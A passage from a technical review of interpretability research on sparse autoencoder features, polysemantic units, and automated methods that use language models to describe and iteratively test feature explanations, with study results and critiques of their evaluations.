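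The average effect was small. On GPT-2 large, features' tendency to fire together fell by 7.5%, and the average score of their descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1 where guessing scores 0. Only 51.6% of features scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. Squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The Gemma results are more tentative, because Levinson had not finished training those SAEs when he compared them.

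The individual scores suggest that separating a mixed feature doesn't always improve the descriptions. The single "too" feature scored 0.727, while the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174. The "let" feature scored 0.641, and its replacements scored 0.646, 0.497 and 0.273. This makes sense if the original features responded to the words themselves, because "the word 'too'" is easier to state and apply than a rule about which kind of "too" is meant. The separated features are still better for changing the model's behaviour about one kind of cookie.

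### Mixing among the most active features

An average over features can also hide where the mixing is. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked each one's features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands or tens of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation.

To test a description, they gave a language model three inputs, one each from the feature's low, middle and high activation ranges, and asked it to order them using only the description. Random guessing gets the full order right one time in six. Accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest.

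The 2.3-point gap is small and varied by type of SAE. For BatchTopK SAEs, the score rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter of features to 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. But Zhang and Wang also checked 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, which required no judgments from a language model. Dominant features were again less likely to fire within a single concept, so poor descriptions are less likely to explain the result.

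The overall level may matter more than the gap. In more than a third of cases, the description did not lead to the right order. Some of these failures probably occurred because the explainer wrote the description from strongly activating examples. Even so, a typical description of a dictionary feature is an unreliable guide to activation strength.

Dominant features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Two features count as near-duplicates if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Near-duplicates don't necessarily fire together. In one SAE, a feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" had similar directions, but the first fired on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both on only seven.

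Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. In their example, an SAE has a separate colour feature for each of several unrelated contexts instead of a single feature for colour. Each feature may look monosemantic, and its description may predict its activations well, while attributing to the context something that belongs to colour in general. Unlike absorption, sharding spreads one direction over features that fire in different contexts.

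### Dictionaries with random parts

All of these studies examine how cleanly an SAE learns about the model, on the assumption that it learns something. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features.

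When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right units.

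For real activations nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with ones they had partly randomised. In one version, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

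| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a property from one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict whether a feature fires, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones and 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on the standard tests do not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

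The conclusion is fair, but "partly random" needs qualifying. The main figures use whichever randomised version did best on each test, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all of them. The 0.87 comes from the version with a soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder was trained without that constraint. The encoder determines when a feature fires, which is what a description is meant to capture, so random decoder directions need not make descriptions worse. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

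The soft-frozen directions were not so random either. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept. A new direction made of 0.8 of the random one and 0.6 of the concept's satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept, so the limit still allows a good deal of learning. When the researchers tightened it to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, the property and editing scores fell slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68. This supports their view that these two tests are easy to pass without well-aligned directions.

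The experiment's clearest result is that an SAE's features can fire on describable sets of inputs even when their directions are far from those the model uses. A description of those inputs may be enough to predict when a feature fires, but it then gives little reason to expect a particular effect from changing the feature's activation.

### The case for dictionary features

Defenders of SAEs can argue that SAE features should be compared with neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) identified the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of several classes and measured how much these sets overlapped. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma 2 2B itself and 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. It was lower still with 65,000 features. The other four datasets, which covered news topics,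 emotions, types of encyclopedia entry and named entities, showed the same pattern.

This is some evidence that a larger SAE does help, contrary to the result for word senses. Both results may hold because parts of speech and news topics are common enough for extra features to separate them, whereas a single meaning of one word is rare. But the larger SAE also had fewer active features, 93 on average instead of 116, so the SAEs differed in more than size. The baseline was also easy to beat, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the model's hidden state, like the BERT coordinates that hardly differed from random directions.

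Bricken and colleagues have a stronger argument. Each feature makes some next words more likely, and SAE training doesn't use this effect. They had Claude describe features from examples that activate them, then used the descriptions to predict which words each feature promoted. The predictions were right 74% of the time for dictionary features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. If the features were only patterns in the text, with no role in the model, we would have little reason to expect their descriptions to predict their effects.

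In the same study, the researchers also trained an SAE on the language model after shuffling its weights, a control that complements the randomised dictionaries. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The dictionary for the real model therefore reflected something the model had learned. Features also recurred between two models trained from different random starts, with a median correlation of 0.72 between each feature and its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

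None of this requires a feature to mean the same thing at every strength. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a unit that responds to several concepts may count as monosemantic if each concept produces its own range of activations. Their separability score measures how distinct those ranges are, from 0 to 1. A neuron whose activation was always 0.8 for concept A and 0.2 for concept B would get a perfect score. For types of encyclopedia entry, the score rose from 0.41 in the model to 0.62 and 0.68 in the two SAEs. Someone who knows what each range means could use the exact activation to tell the concepts apart, but a description of the unit would have to name each concept and give its activation range.

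## Descriptions written by language models

Almost no automatic method describes each concept in a mixed feature and what the feature means at each range of activation strength. Researchers have millions of features to describe, so they use a language model, usually asking it for one short phrase per feature.

### From excerpts to a phrase

The procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2. The team ran a large body of text through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 a few of the excerpts that activated it most, with the activation beside each token, and asked what the neuron responds to. In the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that top excerpts produced better descriptions than random ones.

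Paulo and colleagues apply the same idea to dictionary features, at a cost of about $200 per million features. They record activations over 10 million tokens, then prompt an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, with 40 excerpts in which the feature fires, each 32 tokens long. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each excerpt gives their activation strengths. In a worked example in the prompt, the marked words are idioms such as "over the moon", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

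The prompt discourages descriptions that list several meanings, which mixed features need. It calls for a short statement of what the examples have in common, allows the explainer to leave out uninformative examples, and includes the instruction "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." Llama sometimes lists alternatives anyway, as it did for the feature that fires on buffers, cushions and Buffy.

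Summarising top examples works fairly well for units with a single concept. Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 experiment by Singh, Hsu and colleagues with artificial units, each of which measured how close a text was to a known key phrase. A language model given the phrases with the highest activations recovered the right description for 88% of the units. With a lot of added noise, or a narrower choice of text, it still recovered about 67%. The text came from the same dataset as the key phrases, which probably made the task easier.

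A weak explainer can also produce a poor description. The OpenAI team found that larger models wrote better descriptions, and that even GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Paulo and colleagues later found little difference between Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human writer. Today's models are much stronger than any of these, but an explainer can still describe only the examples it receives.

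### Which excerpts the explainer sees

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 excerpts: taking those that activate the feature most strongly, sampling at random from all those that activate it, or taking an equal number from each decile (tenth) of the activation distribution. They then tested the descriptions on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 that did not activate the feature.

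Descriptions written from the strongest excerpts were best at ruling out inactive text, but they had the lowest average scores because they missed more activating excerpts, especially in the lower deciles. Descriptions written from the wider samples also did worse on weak activations than on strong ones, though the decline was smaller.

Random and decile sampling gave almost identical scores, as expected, because a random sample of 40 activations includes about four from each decile. Neither method ensures that the explainer's examples include those that activate the feature most strongly.

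An explainer might describe the A and B neuron as responding to B, or to A combined with B, depending on how its excerpts are sampled. The neuron fires on 50,950 tokens per million, of which 1,000 contain A. A random sample of 40 misses A 45% of the time. Taking four excerpts from each decile hardly helps. B alone causes 80% of the activations even in the top decile, so the sample still misses A 42% of the time. The 40 strongest excerpts would all contain both A and B, which occur together in only 50 of the activations per million tokens. Sampling from equal-width bands of activation strength would avoid both errors.

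Many dictionary features have few activations to sample from. In a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired.

When Paulo and colleagues removed activation strengths from the explainer's prompt, the median accuracy with which a second model picked out activating excerpts fell only from 74% to 73%. The explainer may be ignoring the strengths, but using them would not raise its score on this test. The second model only has to decide whether a feature fires, so knowing that it fires strongly for A and weakly for B does not help.

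### Vague phrases and missing concepts

When the excerpts have little in common, the explainer can write a description broad enough to cover them all. Paulo and colleagues published descriptions, not selected for quality, of features that were active on a randomly chosen sentence. One begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most of the nouns in English. Another lists nouns for sports, social groups and objects. The first scored 0.68 and 0.56 on two tests where guessing gives 0.5, and the second did about as well. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are also extremely vague.

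The explainer can instead describe only some of the excerpts. This is harder to notice than a vague description, because readers can't tell from a clear phrase that a concept is missing. The OpenAI team had marked one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) later found that the excerpts that activated it most strongly included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

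One response is to keep a single description and change the unit until the description fits. The OpenAI team tried this with random directions in layer 10. They had GPT-4 describe a direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with those predicted from the description, and repeated both steps. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the final directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure optimises the direction for this score, a high score is expected and doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction. The alternative is to keep the unit and write several descriptions.

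### Five descriptions for one feature

PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, groups the excerpts that activate a feature and describes each group separately. It measures the feature's average activation on each 512-token excerpt and takes 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced between the 99th and 100th percentiles of that average. A separate model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm sorts these lists into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes one description per cluster from the 20 excerpts with the highest activation, in which the most active tokens are marked with brackets.

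To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write new texts that fit it and measured how strongly the feature responded to them. The score, called AUC, is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is chance. They compared PRISM's descriptions with OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and, for the other models, with those from a 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also uses the feature's effect on the model's output.

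| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma dictionary features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The improvement from 0.64 to 0.85 on GPT-2 XL is between OpenAI's single description of each neuron and the best of PRISM's five, so part of it could come from having five attempts. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions written for other neurons, the average score was 0.52, but the best of the five scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's description of the right neuron. PRISM's best description scored 0.20 higher than that, which is still good evidence that usually at least one of its five descriptions is partly correct.

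The average is a better test of whether the neuron responds to all five concepts. If the neuron did, text about each concept should activate it more than ordinary text does, and all five descriptions should score well. An average of 0.65 means that many descriptions did not. On Llama's neurons, the average was barely above chance.

Both methods did poorly on dictionary features. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret reliably, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of dictionary features scored much higher than those of neurons. PRISM's sampling may be partly responsible. A dictionary feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would appear in only about 0.5% of excerpts, so roughly half of the 1,000 excerpts PRISM samples for it would contain no activation. But sampling cannot explain why the other method also scored below 0.6. Perhaps newly written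 text rarely contains the exact wording or context that activates such specific features.

PRISM also measures how mixed a feature is by converting its five descriptions into vectors and averaging the cosine similarity of the ten pairs. A low average means the descriptions differ, which suggests the feature is polysemantic. This score partly makes up for the fixed number of clusters. For example, a neuron that responds to units of time still gets five descriptions, but nearly all of them mention units of time.

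Different sets of descriptions can have the same average similarity, though. Suppose four descriptions concern one concept and have similarities of 0.9 to one another, while the fifth concerns another concept and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the four. The average is 0.66, the same as for five descriptions whose similarities are all 0.66. The score also depends on how the explainer writes. Five vague descriptions can resemble one another even if the clusters don't, which may be why the Gemma features scored as the most monosemantic in the study even though their descriptions performed at about chance.

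One of the researchers labelled the clusters for six features without seeing Gemini's descriptions and rated how mixed each feature seemed. The ratings correlated strongly with the automatic scores, but the test was very small and had only one judge. The researcher's and Gemini's labels agreed less well for a mixed neuron in GPT-2 XL. Both sets included special occasions and US presidents, but the researcher's also had separation and encryption where Gemini's had recollection and personal experiences.

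PRISM describes the different concepts a feature combines, but not how the feature's meaning changes with activation strength. It samples only from the 99th percentile of activations upward, and it bases each description on the strongest excerpts in a cluster. If a feature fires in fewer than 1% of excerpts, the sample will include some of its weak activations, but PRISM clusters them together with the strong ones.

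### Splitting a description into conditions

NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues' method, groups descriptions of a neuron rather than excerpts. GPT-4o first writes several long descriptions from the neuron's top-activating excerpts, keeping every plausible pattern. It then splits them into separate conditions, each a full sentence beginning with words such as "This neuron activates when". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, without fixing the number of groups in advance. The condition nearest the centre of each group represents it. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each representative condition several times and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

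Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B received about five descriptions each, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B received between two and three. The final rewriting step raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama.

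This result supports rewriting more than splitting, because NeuronScope was compared with a version that lacked only the final rewriting step and used the same split conditions. Some improvement is also likely because the method tries up to 40 candidates and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues report that NeuronScope outperforms methods that write one description in a single pass, but their comparison with such a method shows only the descriptions, without scores. Whether several separate descriptions predict a neuron's activations better than one good summary remains open.

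The NeuronScope examples also suggest that the number of descriptions is not a reliable count of a neuron's concepts. For one Llama neuron, the older method described the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and populated places anywhere in the world. These differ in generality, like nuclear weapons and international conflict in the news classifier. If the neuron fires for towns everywhere, the broadest description covers all three. If it fires weakly for most towns and strongly for Rolla, a single description that mentioned activation strength would be better, but NeuronScope doesn't look at different activation ranges.

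Splitting can also lose a concept. One of the original descriptions of neuron 8893 in layer 5 was entirely about calculation and words such as "compute". The final six descriptions mention comment symbols, plus signs, and faulty or unfinished code, but not calculation. Three of the six overlap because they all concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment. Rewriting also made some of the wording more confident. A condition about encountering a plus sign became a claim that the neuron "achieves its highest activation" on one.

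### Grouping excerpts by the neuron's own input

PRISM groups excerpts by their overall meaning, which may have little to do with why a neuron fired. If a neuron responds to the word "too", an excerpt about cooking and one about football could end up in different clusters, although the neuron fires on both for the same reason. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) instead groups excerpts by the information that reaches the neuron.

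A neuron multiplies each of its inputs, h, by the matching weight in its list, w, and adds up the products. Foote's "neuron embedding" is the list of products before the neuron adds them up:

e = h ⊙ w

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Two excerpts can produce the same total from different products, and those differences may correspond to different concepts.

For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 0) and receives (2, 0, 5) from one excerpt and (0, 2, 5) from another. The weighted sum is 2 in both cases. The inputs have a high cosine similarity, 0.86, because they share the same third number, which has a weight of zero. The neuron embeddings are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and their similarity is zero, so a clustering algorithm would separate the excerpts.

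Foote tested this on GPT-2 small, using up to 100 examples per neuron with activations of at least 75% of the neuron's maximum. Clusters merge whenever they are close enough, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. One neuron's examples formed six clusters, and two that both concerned numbers of events were close together. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. An explainer given 40 random examples would have a 45% chance of missing the rare one. But with at most 100 examples, the rare cluster can contain only about two, so a description of it would rest on little evidence.

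Across all neurons, the median distance within a cluster was 0.21 for neuron embeddings and 0.31 for the unweighted inputs. The median distance between clusters was 0.73 for neuron embeddings and 0.63 for the unweighted inputs. Tighter clusters are encouraging, but they don't prove that each cluster corresponds to a concept.

The method also depends on which axes the network uses. In the example above, rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees would leave the neuron's activation on every input unchanged, but both neuron embeddings would become (2, 0, 0) and the two excerpts would look identical. The choice of axes was arbitrary in the first toy network of Elhage and colleagues, and the same may be largely true of the inputs to GPT-2's neurons. The clusters are therefore best treated as suggestions to check against the text.

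The 75% threshold also leaves out meanings that appear only at weaker activations. The A and B neuron has a maximum of 1.2, so only activations of at least 0.9 would qualify. Every example would then contain both concepts, and the method would have no examples of A alone or B alone to separate.

### Describing a direction without examples

Language models can also describe a dictionary feature without seeing any text that activates it. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the feature's direction from the SAE's decoder to a language model's internal activations while the model processes a fixed prompt ending "The target concept is:". They train the layers after that point to complete the sentence with the feature's description. The trained model, called a verbaliser, can describe new features without another search through millions of tokens.

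The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database. Language models had written them from top-activating examples. Meng and colleagues first checked 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the top examples were too varied to show a coherent pattern. The existing description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the full sample.

This result is much less favourable to dictionary features than those of earlier studies, even though it concerns strong activations, where features are usually easiest to describe. However, it comes from one layer of one SAE and relies on the researchers' own judgement. Some of the 155 features may represent a concept that people find hard to recognise, as one of the base64 features did.

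Meng and colleagues therefore removed unclear features before training. Another language model, Qwen3 30B, rated whether the tokens that most strongly activated each feature shared one clear property and whether the description was specific. It gave a low rating to descriptions that listed unrelated meanings, even if each example matched one of them. The test features had to pass the same filter or a stricter one.

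The best verbaliser's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of features that passed the ordinary filter, 56% of those that passed the stricter one, and 81% of a group that the SAE's training method prioritises. Before training, the same language model's descriptions agreed for less than 3% of features in each set. Qwen also counted two descriptions as agreeing if one was more general than the other, so "animals" would match "dogs". The scores therefore show that a verbaliser can often find the right subject, but they are weaker evidence of whether its description is too broad.

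The verbaliser's description was sometimes more accurate than Neuronpedia's. For a feature whose strongest token was consistently "forever", Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser's was "forever".

These scores don't apply to mixed features, because the filter excluded as many of them as possible from training and testing. An experiment with pairs of features suggests that the verbaliser might describe only the overlap between a mixed feature's concepts. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for love and coffee, the verbaliser wrote "love of coffee". A mixed feature that fires for either concept could have a direction much like that sum. If the verbaliser described it the same way, a reader would not expect the feature to fire on a text about coffee prices.

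Activation strength is a more basic problem because a feature's decoder direction is the same whether the feature is weakly or strongly active. The direction therefore gives the verbaliser no direct information about which inputs activate the feature weakly.

### Describing everything active on one token

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes all of a layer's activations on one token together, rather than one feature at a time. A model called the verbaliser turns the activations into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

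With this training objective alone, the two models could develop a private code that people cannot read. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The finished systems, built for three Claude models, recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced this share only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

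A unit with several meanings is less of a problem here because the description applies to only one token. If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, the description only has to mention whichever is present. But it doesn't cover what the neuron responds to elsewhere, so it can't replace a general description of the neuron.

The verbaliser may also leave out weakly represented concepts. Suppose a layer represents one concept at strength 1 and another at strength 0.2, in directions at right angles. The weaker concept accounts for only about 4% of the squared length of the activations (0.04/1.04), so training only weakly encourages the verbaliser to mention it.

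The text also contains many false details, and training did not reduce their rate. The description of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general subject were more reliable, and so were claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any important finding by another method.

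Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. They imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as being "the model deciding to soften bad news". If the words alone are enough for the reconstructor, the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

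The objection is strongest for claims about what the model is doing or intends, which matter most in a safety audit and are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy and they tested only claims about the input text. The objection applies less to descriptions of what makes a feature activate, because anyone can test them on new text.

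## Refining a description by testing it on new examples

Researchers can test a description of a feature by using it to predict how the feature will respond to new text, then running that text through the model. If the prediction is wrong, the description needs changing. In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2, the team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a neuron's description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description to fit the results. This raised the descriptions' scores, and later methods repeat the process over several rounds.

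In each round, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and others that should not. If the feature doesn't activate on text that fits the description, the description is too broad and needs narrowing. If the feature activates on text that doesn't fit, the description is incomplete. It can be widened if the unexpected text resembles what it already covers, as when a description of the Golden Gate Bridge is extended to other bridges. If the unexpected text has nothing in common with what the description covers, the feature needs a second description.

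The most useful tests are examples for which competing descriptions predict different activations. A sentence about a pet cat can distinguish "dogs" from "pets", for instance, whereas more sentences about dogs don't help because both descriptions predict that the feature will activate on them.

### One feature, test by test

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a dictionary feature in Qwen3-4B, an open language model. The Neuronpedia database described the feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't".

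In the positive examples, the feature fired on "can't" as expected, regardless of apostrophe style, surrounding punctuation or line breaks. This rules out a dependence on one exact spelling or layout, but it is still consistent with the original description, because "can't" is a negative contraction.

The second test used "won't" and the tenth used "don't". Both words fit Neuronpedia's description, but the activation was zero each time. These hard negatives show that the feature does not respond to all negative contractions.

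A minimally different pair changes only one thing. "Can't" and "don't" share an ending, so comparing them shows that the ending alone doesn't activate the feature. The final description limits the feature to the "'t" that follows "can". Comparing "I can't swim" with "I cannot swim" would show whether the contraction matters or only the meaning. If the final description is right, "cannot" should not activate the feature.

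The final description also mentions occasional "spillover", or activation on neighbouring tokens. For another feature, which detects "sudden" and "suddenly", the spillover reached the comma and the word "was" in a sentence that began "Suddenly, there was". Someone seeing those weak activations without their context might conclude that the feature has a second meaning related to commas. Testing the feature on a sentence with a comma but no "suddenly" would rule that out.

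Weak activations were more informative for a feature in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Neuronpedia described the feature as responding to land-based contexts such as habitats, animals and planets. In the tests, it responded strongly to the word "terrestrial", less strongly to some fragments of the word, and weakly to "aquatic" when it appeared in a list with "terrestrial". The response to "aquatic" could mean that the feature represents habitats in general, or that it responded only because "terrestrial" was nearby. Replacing "terrestrial" with "marine" in the same list would help distinguish between these explanations.

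### Finding negatives that are close enough

Randomly chosen negative examples rarely expose a description that is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, but its description is just "locks". If one sentence in a thousand mentions a lock of any sort, 50 random sentences have only about a 5% chance of including one, so the description will nearly always pass the test.

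Han and colleagues tested a Gemma feature of this kind with "He turned the lock on the door," which was more informative than dozens of random sentences could have been. The feature stayed at its baseline for that sentence and for the name "Sherlock", but locking code in Python, C++ and Java activated it.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for such negatives systematically by choosing sentences that resemble the activating ones. With these harder tests, they found that existing methods tend to produce descriptions that are too broad and overlook polysemanticity.

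Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also had the explainer write each description as separate components and search through a tree of revisions. Components should make it easier to correct a description of a mixed feature. If a test shows that the part about cars is wrong, the explainer can change that part and keep the part about cats. A tree can also keep several lines of revision open, so one bad change doesn't necessarily spoil the result. The researchers report that both changes improved the descriptions.

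### Testing several descriptions in parallel

A poor first guess can mislead every later round, so in SAGE, GPT-5 starts by proposing several descriptions based on the ten strongest examples. At least one must concern what should *not* activate the feature. GPT-5 then writes a test text for each description and sees how strongly the text activates the feature. It accepts a description after a strong response, refines the wording after a partial match, and rejects the description after repeated failures. If the result contradicts the prediction outright, it can also keep the description and try a different text to find out why. If several descriptions that don't overlap survive, the final account includes them all.

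Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features in each of four layers of three models. They had a language model write new sentences from each description and measured the share that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum in the top examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, this share was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The difference was much smaller for the correlation between predicted and real activations on existing text, which was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

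The larger gain comes from a test that closely resembles SAGE's own method, since SAGE keeps descriptions that lead to text that strongly activates the feature. The smaller gain is better evidence about the whole activation range, because that test included text with low and moderate activations.

This preference for strong activations could hide a weaker meaning. The A and B neuron reaches 1.2 when both concepts are present, so a sentence would need an activation above 0.6 to count as a success. A correct description of B would fail every time, because B alone gives 0.2. A description of A could pass every test, because new texts about A would activate the neuron and near misses would not. Nothing about A would lead GPT-5 to try B, although B alone causes 98% of the neuron's firings, so even careful testing would not make up for a starting set that contains only the strongest examples.

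### Whether revised descriptions win

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that can search for features and describe them. It uses an agent, a language model that chooses its own next step and can use tools, such as running text through the model under study. For each description, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures, looks at where the best one does poorly, and proposes revisions.

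They tested this on Gemma 2, with up to four rounds of revision. The table shows how often each description came first in the final ranking.

| Winning description | Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | GPT-4o mini, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 16.7% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 34.0% | 39.1% |
| Round 1 | 16.7% | 24.5% | 27.0% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
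| Round 2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| Round 3 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Round 4 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 23.0% | 18.1% |
| Number of features | 60 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1,500 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats the first description, because the best description came from one of the four rounds of revision for about 80% of features with Gemini and Claude and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But with four revisions and one original, a revision would be best 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's revisions did worse than chance. Comparing the first description with only the last one would be a fairer test.

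Individual cases are more encouraging. One feature's first description was about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text is informal French, and all ranked above the original.

Even here, the scores varied for reasons that had little to do with the wording. One measure is the difference in average activation between the texts that should activate the feature and those that should not, divided by the spread of the activations. It was 2.24 after the first round, 2.53 after the second, −0.72 after the third and 1.39 after the fourth. The negative value means that the feature was more active on the texts that should not activate it. Yet all four descriptions were about informal French in discussions of technology, in slightly different words. The agent writes new test texts for each description, with only 12 on each side, so the result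 seems to depend heavily on which texts it writes. Testing a pair of informal French sentences, one about a broken printer and one about dinner, would show whether technology belongs in the description.

The agent flags a feature as polysemantic when descriptions with different meanings do about equally well. It flagged one feature whose two leading descriptions were "Coding snippets and equations" and terms related to medical research. Texts written for the coding description clearly activated the feature more than their controls did. For the medical description, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), though that description did well on measures that rely on a language model's judgement. So the feature may represent two concepts, or it may represent only one, with the other description plausible but wrong.

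*Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a study of agents that also run experiments on new text, reports a clearer gain. On hard-to-interpret dictionary features, the agents' descriptions improved prediction accuracy by 7.7% over existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. The study concludes that some seemingly uninterpretable features may just need more than one attempt at interpretation.

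Other methods add further steps to testing. Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope first splits a description into separate conditions. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) also changes the feature's activation and observes the model's output.

### Training an explainer on the results

Testing and revising each feature's description separately is slow. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses test results to train a language model that describes new features in a single pass. Like Meng and colleagues' verbaliser, this model receives a feature's decoder direction and no example text.

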